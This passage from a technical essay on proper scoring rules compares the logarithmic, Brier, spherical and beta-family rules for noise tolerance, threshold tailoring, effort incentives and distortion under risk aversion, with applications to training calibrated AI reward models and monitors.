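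(1 − η)·L + η·(C − L)/(K − 1).

This is a constant plus a multiple of L, and the multiplier is positive as long as the true label remains the most common one, so the noise does not change the best prediction. But a symmetric loss can never be strictly proper, because a reporter that thinks all K outcomes are equally likely expects a loss of C/K from every report and so has no reason to choose the honest one.

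The Brier and spherical rules are a compromise. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier loss if the event happens and the Brier loss if it doesn't add up to between 0.5 and 1, while the same sum for the logarithmic rule ranges from about 1.4 to infinity. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* argues that bounded losses resist noise better because limiting each loss also limits how much this sum can vary. This gives some reason to expect the Brier and spherical rules to cope with noisy labels better than the logarithmic rule, but the large gains in the table come from losses that don't reward honest reporting.

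The logarithmic loss must be bounded carefully if it is to stay proper. *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss* (2026) describes a general way to bound a loss h by replacing it with a multiple of 1 − 1/(1 + b·h), where b sets the steepness. If h is the logarithmic loss and b = 1, the bounded loss is badly improper. When the true frequency is 80%, a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting about 99.3%.

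A proper alternative is the power family, which Shao and colleagues trace to the economist Reinhard Selten. When outcome i happens, it can be written as

(α·qᵢ^(α−1) − (α − 1)·Σ qⱼ^α − 1) / (α − 1), with α > 1.

Setting α = 2 gives the many-outcome Brier score, and the formula approaches ln qᵢ as α approaches 1. The best score is always 0 and the worst is −α/(α − 1), which is −2 for the Brier score and −11 for α = 1.1. Developers can therefore adjust the worst score by changing α and still have a strictly proper rule.

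### Selten's argument for the Brier score

Selten (1998) wanted a way to compare theories that predict experimental results. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, he proved that the Brier rule is the only one, up to scaling and added constants, that meets four requirements. The rule must be strictly proper, renaming the outcomes must not change the scores, and neither must adding an outcome with probability zero. The controversial requirement is the fourth, *neutrality*, under which the expected loss from reporting r when the truth is p must equal the expected loss from reporting p when the truth is r. Bickel notes that Savage had already proved that only the Brier rule has this symmetry for yes-or-no events.

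Under neutrality, a rule for comparing two theories should not favour either one before anyone knows which is right. Suppose one theory says that an event has probability 0.5 and another says 0.001. Under the logarithmic rule, believing the second theory when the first is true adds 2.76 to the expected loss, while believing the first when the second is true adds only 0.69. Under the Brier rule, either mistake adds 0.249.

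Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a billion, and it happens, their logarithmic scores differ by 6.9, while their Brier scores differ by about 0.000002. The logarithmic gap is as large as the one between a forecaster who was certain of the outcome and one who gave it one chance in a thousand. The objection is persuasive for laboratory experiments, where nobody can measure such small frequencies, but less so for estimates of nuclear accident risk, where a thousandfold error could change what people decide to build. Neutrality has a similar weakness, because treating a real danger as negligible can do far more harm than the opposite mistake.

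### The spherical score as an angle

The spherical score depends only on the direction of the report. Draw the belief as an arrow from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p), and the report as an arrow to (q, 1 − q). The two spherical scores, S₁ and S₀, satisfy S₁² + S₀² = 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, in the same direction as the report. The expected score p·S₁ + (1 − p)·S₀ is then

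√(p² + (1 − p)²) · cos(angle between belief and report).

The length of the belief arrow is fixed, so the reporter can only change the angle, and the best angle is zero. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) gives a similar proof by drawing the line that touches the circle at the honest report. That line is perpendicular to the belief arrow, and the rest of the circle lies below it.

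Under the spherical score, a belief of 0.8 is the vector (0.8, 0.2), which lies 14.0° above the horizontal axis, and a report of 0.7 is the vector (0.7, 0.3), which lies 23.2° above it. The cosine of the 9.2° angle between them is 0.987, so the misreport loses 1.3% of the expected score for an honest report. Because only the direction counts, a reporter could state weights of 4 and 1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 and receive the same score.

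Jose (2009) proved in *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* that the spherical rule also follows from a set of axioms. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, by d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, reports that these include a neutrality axiom different from Selten's. The formula above has a symmetry of this general kind, because the expected loss as a share of the honest score is 1 − cos(angle), which stays the same if belief and report are swapped. The logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules are therefore each unique under their own axioms, so choosing among them still requires deciding which axioms matter.

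### Should a rule reward closeness?

Forecasters often can't report their exact belief, for example because a form only accepts multiples of 10%. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, therefore asked for more than strict propriety. He called a rule *effective* if, for some definition of distance, the expected score always falls as the report gets farther from the belief. The Brier rule qualifies because its expected loss grows with the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the believed ones. The spherical rule qualifies if distance is defined as the angle between them.

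Nau (1985) replied in *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?* that, for yes-or-no events, the expected score under every strictly proper rule already rises as the report moves towards the belief from either side. He showed that the effectiveness requirement adds only a kind of transitivity to strict propriety. The logarithmic rule violates this transitivity, but Nau found it hard to justify as a requirement on behaviour.

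Three forecasts show the sort of cycle that a distance rules out:

- A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
- B = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)
- C = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3)

Under the logarithmic rule, a reporter that believes A but has to report B or C loses 0.57 with B and 0.76 with C. One that believes B does better with C than with A, by the same margin, and one that believes C does better with A than with B. If these losses increased with the distance between forecasts, B would be closer to A than C is, C closer to B than A is, and A closer to C than B is, which is impossible. Under the Brier rule, all three forecasts are equally far apart. But no reporter holds all three beliefs at once, so it is hard to see what harm the cycle does. Nau's reply seems right, and closeness is at most a minor reason to prefer a bounded rule.

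### Where the Brier and spherical rules differ

For a yes-or-no event, the curvature G″ is constant for the Brier rule and highest at even odds for the spherical rule. On Bickel's scale, the spherical rule penalizes a small error about 20% more than the Brier rule does at even odds, and less than half as much near certainty. There, both penalties are so small that other influences on training could easily outweigh them. Both rules are therefore poor choices for anyone who needs to tell 99% from 99.99%, and the spherical rule is the worse of the two.

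With many outcomes the order changes. Suppose m outcomes are equally likely and a reporter wrongly rules out half of them, dividing its probability evenly among the rest. The expected loss is 1/m under the many-outcome Brier rule and about 0.29/√m under the spherical rule:

| Number of outcomes | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0013 |

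The logarithmic loss is infinite in every row. When a model spreads its probability over a large vocabulary, the spherical and Brier losses both become small, but the spherical loss shrinks less.

### Yes-or-no questions and probabilities written as text

One of the main arguments for the logarithmic score is that the Brier and spherical rules can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. This argument loses its force for an agent that states its confidence in a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Bickel points out that with only two outcomes, all three rules rank the reports on a question identically.

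The two rules can still rank forecasters differently on totals over several questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.6 to the right outcome on each of ten yes-or-no questions, while another gives 0.999 to their chosen answer each time and is right on nine. The cautious forecaster wins under the logarithmic rule, −5.1 to −6.9, but the confident one wins under the Brier rule, −1.0 to −1.6. If the label on the missed question was a mistake, the Brier ranking is the better one. If the label was correct, the confident forecaster's error rate is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic ranking, since they implied they would be wrong once in a thousand times and were wrong once in ten.

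The other argument concerns the fading Brier gradient, which arises when a model turns a reward gap into a probability through a sigmoid. When an agent instead writes "99%" as text, reinforcement learning makes those tokens more or less likely according to the reward they earned. It doesn't differentiate the score with respect to the number, so the sigmoid's slope doesn't affect the update. If the answer is wrong, writing 99% earns a Brier score of −0.98 and writing 50% earns −0.25, a difference that clearly rewards the agent for being less confident.

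### Who trains with bounded scores

Some developers of such agents use the Brier score alone. Damani and colleagues used it for stated confidence, and Ye and colleagues used it for news forecasts. Developers of small decision models, which assign probabilities to listed options without writing text, tend to combine the Brier score with the logarithmic score. *Narrow Decision Models* adds a Brier term to the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For ordered scales such as urgency, it uses the ranked probability score instead, which penalizes probability more the farther it is from the true level.

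The paper adds the quadratic (Brier) term because it is bounded, which is meant to stop a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The effect is probably modest, because the logarithmic term keeps its full weight. With the logarithmic loss alone, a mislabelled yes-or-no example produces about twice as large a gradient with respect to the logit when the model gave the recorded label probability 0.01 as when it gave it 0.5. With the Brier loss added, the gradient is about 1.35 times as large.

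Laya, an open decision model from Convai Innovations, mixes the logarithmic and spherical scores and adds the ranked probability score for ordered scales. To test whether the extra terms help, Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, trained models on biomedical questions with either the full mixture or the logarithmic score alone, using two model designs and three runs of each. The mixture raised accuracy, adjusted for guessing, by 0.2 points in one design and 0.5 in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. After temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence using separate data, the calibration errors were 4.4% and 3.9% with the mixture, and 4.0% and 3.8% without it.

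Many of Deka's training labels came from the subject tags of a medical database, where a missing tag doesn't always mean the subject is absent. The bounded term made no clear difference, although one might expect it to help with such data. Because the mixture kept the logarithmic score, the experiment doesn't show how a purely bounded rule would have done.

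## The case for designing the rule around its use

The arguments for the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores are meant to identify one rule to use everywhere. Another view is that the best rule depends on what people will do with the probability. A security team that investigates every alert above 5% needs a model that can tell 3% from 8%, but gains almost nothing from one that can tell 60% from 65%. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that anyone comparing imperfect forecasters must choose a rule to suit the application.

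### A proper rule as a bundle of bets

Consider a bet that wins 1 − c if an event happens and loses c if it doesn't. A reporter with belief p expects p·(1 − c) − (1 − p)·c = p − c from it, so the bet is worth taking exactly when p is above the threshold c. Now suppose a questioner offers one such bet at every threshold between 0 and 1, multiplies its stakes by a weight ω(c), and uses the report q to settle which bets the reporter takes: all those with thresholds below q and none above. An honest report takes every good bet and no bad one. The total winnings are

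S₁(q) = ∫₀^q (1 − c)·ω(c) dc and S₀(q) = −∫₀^q c·ω(c) dc.

With ω(c) = 2 everywhere, these equal 2q − q² and −q², which is the Brier score with 1 added when the event happens. A reporter that believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 turns down the bets with c between 0.7 and 0.8, each worth 0.8 − c in expectation. With weight 2, these add up to 0.010, the same loss as before.

The weight ω is the curvature G″ of the expected-score function. Essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of such bets. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) trace this result for smooth rules to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and its most general form to Schervish in 1989. Buja and colleagues treat each bet as a decision in which a false alarm carries a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c, so the weights show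 which decisions a rule weights most heavily.

The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, as if the user's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithmic rule gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts equal weight on equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, so the range from odds of 1:1,000 to 1:100 counts as much as the range from 1:10 to 1:1. A rule with all its weight at 0.5 rewards only naming the more likely outcome.

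### A monitor with an alarm at 5%

Suppose a monitor reads an AI agent's actions and states the probability that each one is harmful, and a person reviews anything above 5%. That threshold makes sense if missing a harmful action is 19 times as bad as a needless review. A rule with all its weight at 0.05 would express this exactly, but Buja and colleagues consider such rules unsuitable for fitting. The score changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so it gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction. They suggest spreading the weight around the threshold with the *beta family*:

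ω(c) ∝ c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic rule and α = β = 1 the Brier rule. To aim at a particular threshold, a designer can match either the mean of the weights, α/(α + β), or their peak, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). The choice matters for low thresholds. With α = 1 and β = 19 the mean is 0.05, but the weight is highest at 0. With α = 2 and β = 20 the peak is at 0.05, and the weight divides as follows. (The logarithmic rule has infinite total weight, so its column covers only thresholds from 0.1% to 99.9%.)

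| Thresholds | Beta(2, 20) | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 6.5% | 2% | 22% |
| 2% to 20% | 87.7% | 18% | 18% |
| 20% to 50% | 5.8% | 30% | 10% |
| Above 50% | 0.001% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose one monitor estimates a probability of 0.08 but reports 0.03, so nobody reviews the action, and another estimates 0.9 but reports 0.5, which still triggers a review. The second mistake loses 64 times as much expected score as the first under the Brier rule, and 12 times as much under the logarithmic rule. Under Beta(2, 20), the first mistake loses about 2,400 times as much as the second.

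Larger values of α and β narrow the peak. Buja and colleagues propose choosing its width by testing on held-out data. One reason they give for not making it too narrow is that people rarely know the costs of their mistakes precisely, so the weight should cover the plausible range. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 8) as rewards for a language model, but neither gave more accurate forecasts overall than the Brier or logarithmic reward.

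### When tailoring helps a fitted model

Tailoring the rule helps when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the rule affects where the model's errors fall. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with 4,000 artificial data points, based on an example by Hand and Vinciotti. The true boundary between cases with probabilities above and below any threshold is a straight line, but the lines for different thresholds are not parallel, so no single linear model fits them all. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses the logarithmic score, produced a line for the 30% threshold that ran in nearly the direction that suits 50%. A beta-family rule tailored to the 30% threshold produced a line close to the true one.

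The gain on real data was much smaller. Buja and colleagues used medical records of 724 Pima Indian patients to predict diabetes, and compared logistic regression with a rule aimed at 90%, using 200 random test sets for each. The tailored rule's mistakes were significantly less serious overall at a threshold of 95%. It had a borderline advantage at 90% and did slightly worse at 50%.

They expect flexible models to gain less from tailoring than linear ones. A large language model fine-tuned as a monitor is very flexible, so the case for tailoring is weaker for that monitor than for a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal states.

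Tailoring the score also makes the monitor harder to train. With a sigmoid, the gradient derived earlier is (q − y)·ω(q)·q(1 − q), where y is the label. Under Beta(2, 20), the gradient from a harmful action is about 7,000 times smaller when the monitor gives it a probability of 0.5 than when it gives it 0.05, so a monitor that started training at even odds would hardly learn. The simplest remedy is to train with the logarithmic score first, or to mix some of it into the tailored score.

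The loss is also no longer convex. Buja and colleagues prove that, with a sigmoid, the beta family gives convex losses only when α and β lie between −1 and 0, which excludes even the Brier rule. They think the danger is modest as long as the model's errors pull its probabilities towards the threshold, but an overfitted model tends to push them away from it.

They also show that every strictly proper rule has a matching *link*, a function that can replace the sigmoid and makes the gradient exactly q − y. This weakens one argument for the logarithmic score, that its gradient does not fade, because that property depends on pairing the score with the sigmoid. The argument still holds for a Bradley–Terry reward model, where the sigmoid is part of the model.

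A designer who doesn't know how the model will be used can't choose the weights. A monitor tuned for review at 5% would be a poor basis for a later policy of shutting the agent down at 60%, because its training put almost no weight near 60%. Reward models are harder, since the next stage of training uses their raw outputs as rewards and there may be no threshold at all. An assistant that answers the public serves people with many different thresholds, so its designer would have to spread the weight widely and would end up with something close to a standard rule.

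### Paying for the last step

A reporter that can investigate before it answers also has to decide how much to find out. Every strictly proper rule gives a higher expected score to a better-informed reporter, but the rules differ in how much they pay for each step. On Bickel's scale, where ignorance earns 0 and certainty earns 1, an honest reporter's expected score rises by these amounts:

| Change in belief | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
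|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Of the three rules, the spherical rule gives the largest reward for a rough idea, and the logarithmic rule gives the largest for the last steps toward certainty. But a reporter cannot be sure of moving from 0.9 to 0.99, because new evidence may point the other way. Suppose a test would raise a belief of 0.9 to 0.99 about 82% of the time and otherwise lower it to 0.5. Running it adds 0.22 to the expected score under the logarithmic rule, 0.14 under the Brier rule and 0.11 under the spherical rule. If the reporter must give up 0.18 in the same units to run the test, only the logarithmic rule makes it worthwhile.

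Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, studied this choice in a model where an expert must predict tomorrow's flip of a coin of unknown bias. The expert initially considers every bias equally likely and can flip the coin today as many times as it likes, at a fixed price per flip. After n flips, one more is worth about p(1 − p)·G″(p)/(2n²), and the expert stops when this falls below the price. Under the logarithmic rule, this value is the same for every p at a given n. Under the Brier rule, it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the expert flips a coin that lands heads 99% of the time only about a fifth as many times as a fair coin.

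To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that an expert who knows nothing about the coin's bias earns 0 and one who knows it exactly earns 1 on average. When flips are cheap, the expert's average error is proportional to an index, which is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the Brier rule and 0.296 for the spherical rule. Neyman and colleagues also derive the best possible rule, which has an index of 0.253. Because the error falls only with the fourth root of the payment, matching the logarithmic rule's precision would take about a third more money with the Brier rule and two thirds more with the spherical rule.

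The ranking of the rules changes if large errors matter much more than small ones. The logarithmic rule produces small errors near 0 and 1 and larger ones in the middle. The Brier rule is slightly better than the other two at minimising the average eighth power of the error, and the spherical rule is the best of the three for very high powers. So even in this simple model, a designer has to know which errors are harmful before choosing a rule.

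### The rule that pays most for effort

The largest incentive to gather evidence comes from a rule that hardly anyone would choose for eliciting exact probabilities. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) considers a reporter that can answer from its prior belief or work to gather evidence first. Among rules with scores between 0 and 1, the one that makes the evidence most valuable to the reporter has a V-shaped G, with its point at the average prior belief. In terms of bets, this rule puts all the weight on a single threshold, so the reporter bets only on whether the event is more or less likely than it seemed beforehand.

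If the prior is 0.5 and the evidence will move the belief to 0.9 or 0.1, seeing the evidence raises the expected score by 0.40 under the V-shaped rule, 0.20 under the spherical rule and 0.16 under the Brier rule. If the evidence is weaker and moves the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4, the gains are 0.10, 0.014 and 0.010. With weak enough evidence, the V-shaped rule's gain can exceed the Brier rule's by any factor.

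The V-shaped rule isn't strictly proper, because a reporter that believes the probability is 0.6 expects the same score from reporting 0.99. Li and colleagues note that bending the lines of the V slightly makes the rule strictly proper while barely weakening the incentive. But the reporter then has only a slight reason to report 0.6 accurately.

The designer must also know the prior, which changes as evidence comes in. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that a rule that maximises effort for one prior may fail to motivate the same effort for another. Suppose the point of the V is at 0.5 and early evidence has already raised the belief to 0.8. A further test that would move the belief to 0.95 or 0.6 does not raise the reporter's expected score, because the reporter makes the same bet either way. Under the Brier rule, the test would still raise the expected score.

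When the designer doesn't know the prior, a standard rule again looks sensible. Li and colleagues prove that if the V-shaped rule would pay x for the evidence, the Brier rule pays at least x², and no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times that. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, assume that the designer knows only a set of ways the evidence might move the belief, and they maximise the payment in the worst case. The Brier rule is then optimal in a limit where each update is very small, and the logarithmic rule is optimal for a reporter that learns a frequency by counting successes and failures.

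All of this concerns reporters that choose how much effort to make. A fitted reward model doesn't choose, because its developers decide how much data and computation it gets. A language model that can search or reason at length does choose, but its effort counts against it only if the reward includes a penalty for searches or tokens. Without a penalty, every strictly proper rule already gives the model an incentive to gather useful evidence.

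### Undoing a known utility function

A designer can also adapt a rule to the reporter's attitude to risk. Suppose the reporter values money according to an increasing function u. Bickel, citing Winkler, suggests taking any proper score T and paying u⁻¹(T), where u⁻¹ is the inverse of u. The reporter then values the payment at u(u⁻¹(T)) = T, so maximising expected utility means maximising the expected proper score, and honest reporting is again optimal.

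For example, if the utility of money is its square root, the designer pays the square of the score. Adding 1 to the Brier score makes it run from 0 to 1. Someone who reports 0.8 then scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and receives 0.92 or 0.13. The utility of each payment equals the score.

Bickel points out that the designer may know neither the form of u nor its parameters, and a wrong guess can cause large errors. If the reporter in this example is risk-neutral, its best report is 3p − 1 for beliefs p between one third and two thirds, so it reports 0.8 when it believes 0.6. For any belief above two thirds, it reports 1. An agent trained to maximise its average reward is risk-neutral in this sense, so a correction copied from experiments with people would teach it to exaggerate.

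## How each rule distorts the reports of a risk-averse reporter

A designer who doesn't know how risk-averse a reporter is cannot correct the resulting distortion, but can still work out its direction and rough size. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example. An analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and an investor pays for the forecast using a Brier rule with a maximum payment of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer.

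### Why reports move towards one half

Suppose the reporter values a score x at u(x), where u is its utility function. It chooses the report q that maximizes

p·u(S₁(q)) + (1 − p)·u(S₀(q)).

Economists call the best q, as a function of the belief p, the *response function*. For a risk-neutral reporter it is simply q = p. Since S₁ rises at the rate (1 − q)·G″(q) and S₀ falls at the rate q·G″(q), expected utility changes at the rate

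G″(q)·[p(1 − q)·u′(S₁(q)) − (1 − p)q·u′(S₀(q))].

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more score. At the best report the bracket is zero, which gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁(q))/u′(S₀(q)).

The reported odds are therefore the believed odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities.

For a risk-averse reporter, u′ falls as the score rises. The usual logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules are symmetric, so S₁ and S₀ are equal at q = 0.5, and S₁ is larger when q > 0.5. Suppose p is above one half but below 1. At the honest report, q = p, the bracket equals p(1 − p)·[u′(S₁(p)) − u′(S₀(p))], which is negative, so the reporter gains by lowering the report. At q = 0.5 the marginal utilities are equal and the bracket is positive, so the reporter gains by raising it. The bracket falls steadily as q increases, so there is exactly one best report, and it lies between one half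 and the belief. By symmetry, the same is true for beliefs below one half.

Winkler and Murphy showed this shading in 1970 for the Brier rule with particular utility functions. Armantier and Treich proved it for every proper rule that gives both outcomes the same score at a report of one half, and also proved that a more risk-averse reporter shades more.

A reporter that likes risk has the opposite bias, because its marginal utility rises with the score. Strong enough risk seeking pushes the report to 0 or 1. For example, if utility is the square of the spherical score, expected utility rises with q over the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever p is above one half, so a reporter that believes the probability is 0.51 reports 1.

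Risk aversion pulls reports towards one half only because the rules are symmetric, and a stake in the outcome changes the value they are pulled towards. Suppose a reporter with logarithmic utility receives a Brier payment of 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, plus a bonus of 1 if it happens. The bonus already leaves the reporter well off if the event happens, so it lowers its report to earn more if the event doesn't. If it believes the probability is 0.5, its best report is 0.36. Armantier and Treich show that a bonus of 0.5 would make honesty optimal at a belief of 0.25, and that with a bonus of 1 the report is too low at every belief strictly between 0 and 1.

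### A belief of 0.9

With logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, marginal utility is 1/x. Under the spherical rule, S₁/S₀ = q/(1 − q), so for a belief of 0.9 the condition becomes

q/(1 − q) = 9 × (1 − q)/q.

The squared odds must be 9, so the odds are 3 and the best report is 0.75. Under the Brier payments above, without the bonus, the best report is about 0.78. Reporting 0.78 lowers the average payment from 0.91 to about 0.90, but raises the payment in the bad case from 0.19 to about 0.39. Other utility functions can shift the report further. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which quadratic utility lowered the report to 0.26 below a belief of 0.9 under the Brier rule.

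Logarithmic utility does not work with the logarithmic score, whose values are negative. The usual choice there is constant absolute risk aversion, u(x) = −exp(−x/R), where R is the reporter's *risk tolerance*. A reporter of this kind is roughly indifferent about a coin toss that wins R or loses half of R, and its choices don't change if someone adds the same amount to every payment. If the rule pays a + b·ln q when the event happens and a + b·ln(1 − q) when it doesn't, the ratio of marginal utilities is

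exp(−(b/R)·[ln q − ln(1 − q)]) = (q/(1 − q))^(−b/R).

Moving this factor to the other side gives the closed form that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, also derive:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + b/R)).

The reporter raises its honest odds to a power below 1. With b/R = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.88. With b/R = 1, the power is one half, and the same belief again becomes a report of 0.75. The effect on very confident beliefs is small in percentage points but large in odds. With b/R = 1, a reporter that believes it has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong reports a chance of about one in 33.

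### More than two outcomes

For a list of outcomes, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the best report satisfies

qᵢ = pᵢ·u′(sᵢ(q)) / Σ pⱼ·u′(sⱼ(q)),

where sᵢ is the score when outcome i happens. If the reporter thinks outcome i more likely than outcome j, it also reports a higher probability for i, but the ratio of the two reports is closer to 1 than the ratio of the two beliefs. This compresses the list without necessarily moving each probability towards an equal share. In one of their examples, a reporter with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 faces the logarithmic score with b/R = 1. Its best report is about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The first probability started below one third and ended above it.

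Anyone who acts on such reports may choose the worse option, not just be too cautious. Suppose a firm is choosing between two projects, each of which can end in a large success, a modest success or a failure, and the firm gains equally from either kind of success. One forecaster thinks all three outcomes are equally likely for the first project and reports this honestly, so the firm sees a 33% risk of failure. Another forecaster believes the second project has a 68% chance of large success, no chance of modest success and a 32% chance of failure. With b/R = 1, that forecaster reports a 41% risk of failure, so the firm picks the first project although the forecasters' beliefs favour the second. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such reversals are possible under a broad class of proper rules.

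The wording of the question also affects the best report. If the question is only whether the project will be a large success, the first forecaster believes the probability is one third, but their best report is 41%.

### Which rule distorts least

Bickel compared the three rules for reporters with constant absolute risk aversion, on his common scale. The largest shifts were about 0.20 when R = 1, where the reporter's risk tolerance equals the whole gain from ignorance to certainty, and under 0.04 when R = 10. Solving the condition above for yes-or-no events gives these figures:

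| Rule | Report at belief 0.9, R = 1 | Report at belief 0.999, R = 1 | Largest shift, R = 1 | Report at belief 0.9, R = 10 | Largest shift, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.71 | 0.944 | 0.19 | 0.872 | 0.030 |
| Brier | 0.68 | 0.961 | 0.22 | 0.870 | 0.036 |
| Spherical | 0.66 | 0.973 | 0.24 | 0.871 | 0.038 |

Judged by its largest shift, the logarithmic rule distorts least and the spherical rule most. Bickel traced this to the gap between the score for being right and the score for being wrong. That gap, S₁(q) − S₀(q), equals G′(q), the slope of the expected-score function, and with constant absolute risk aversion the condition for the best report becomes

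ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − G′(q)/R.

A risk-averse reporter shades its reports more where G is steeper. On Bickel's scale, G rises from 0 at even odds to 1 at certainty under all three rules, so the average slope is the same. The logarithmic curve rises largely near certainty and is flatter elsewhere, while the spherical curve is the steepest of the three near even odds.

The order reverses for very confident reporters. As the table shows, a reporter with a belief of 0.999 shades the report most under the logarithmic rule, because the gap has no upper limit under that rule but is bounded under the other two. This weakens Bickel's recommendation of the logarithmic rule for questions about rare disasters, where its sharp treatment of small probabilities is otherwise an advantage.

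The ranking also depends on the scale. These are the best reports for a belief of 0.9 and R = 1 under three ways of setting the size of the payments:

| Rule | Same pay for ignorance and for certainty | Formulas as they stand | Same penalty for a small error at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Spherical | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The last column shows the results with the Brier score doubled and the spherical score multiplied by √2, so that a small misreport lowers the expected score by the same amount under all three rules when the belief is one half. The logarithmic rule then distorts reports most and the spherical rule least. Bickel acknowledges that his ranking does not hold under every scaling, but thinks it hard to justify a scaling under which the rules give different scores for perfect knowledge or for ignorance. That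 is reasonable for an exam or a consultant's fee, but a developer who adds a scoring term to a larger reward and tunes its weight until training works has no particular reason to end up with Bickel's scale.

Bickel also finds that the distortion is small at ordinary stakes. To keep every shift below 0.03 with the logarithmic score on a yes-or-no question, b must stay below about 0.14·R. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, b can be as high as about $1,400. He also cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice among the three rules made little difference, but steeper payments led people to lower the probability they gave to the most likely answer.

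### Why smaller payments may not help

Whether smaller payments reduce the distortion depends on the reporter's utility function. Savage hoped that small payments would keep a reporter's risk aversion out of its answers, and the closed form for the logarithmic score supports him, since the power approaches 1 as b shrinks. Armantier and Treich show that the effect of multiplying all payments by a constant depends on *relative* risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where x is the reporter's income from the rule. Larger payments cause more shading if this quantity rises with income, less if it falls, and the same amount if it is constant. Logarithmic utility has constant relative risk aversion, so the reporter in the spherical example says 0.75 whether the top prize is a cent or a million dollars.

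Cutting the payments narrows the gap between the good and the bad result, which makes the reporter less cautious, but it also leaves the reporter poorer in both cases, which may make it more cautious.

Theory does guarantee honesty in the limit if the reporter has other wealth and finite marginal utility, because over tiny changes any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line. The path to that limit can run the wrong way, however. Armantier and Treich mention the utility function −exp(1/W), where W is total wealth. Suppose a reporter starts with W = 0.1, believes 0.9 and receives a multiple of the Brier payment used earlier:

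| Largest possible payment | Best report |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 |

Cutting the payment a hundredfold makes the report slightly worse, and only a further tenfold cut brings a clear improvement.

Adding a flat fee can work better. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that it reduces shading if the reporter's absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), falls as income rises. With logarithmic utility and the Brier payment, a flat fee of 1 raises the best report for a belief of 0.9 from 0.78 to 0.85. A fee has no effect on a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion.

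No single payment rule elicits exact probabilities from every risk-averse reporter. Liu and Saona prove that, for a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion, paying the inverse utility of a proper score is the only way to make a rule proper. They also show that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule remain proper at every degree of risk aversion. One pays the same whatever the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome that the reporter called more likely happens, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Neither rule can elicit the exact probability. To get that, the designer must know the reporter's attitude to risk or pay in chances of winning a prize.

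### Risk aversion in a training objective

A model's training objective could make it act as if it were risk-averse. Ordinary training is risk-neutral, but if developers pass each score through a curved function f before averaging, f replaces u in all the formulas above. An agent rewarded with the logarithm of its spherical score will learn to report 0.75 when it believes 0.9, even if it has no dislike of risk in any other sense. An agent rewarded with the square of that score will learn to claim certainty. Any compression of large losses that developers add to stabilize training can distort reports in a similar way.

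A curved utility function can also make a reporter honest under an improper rule. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that a reporter with logarithmic utility is honest under the improper linear score, because the logarithm of that score is the logarithmic score, which is proper.

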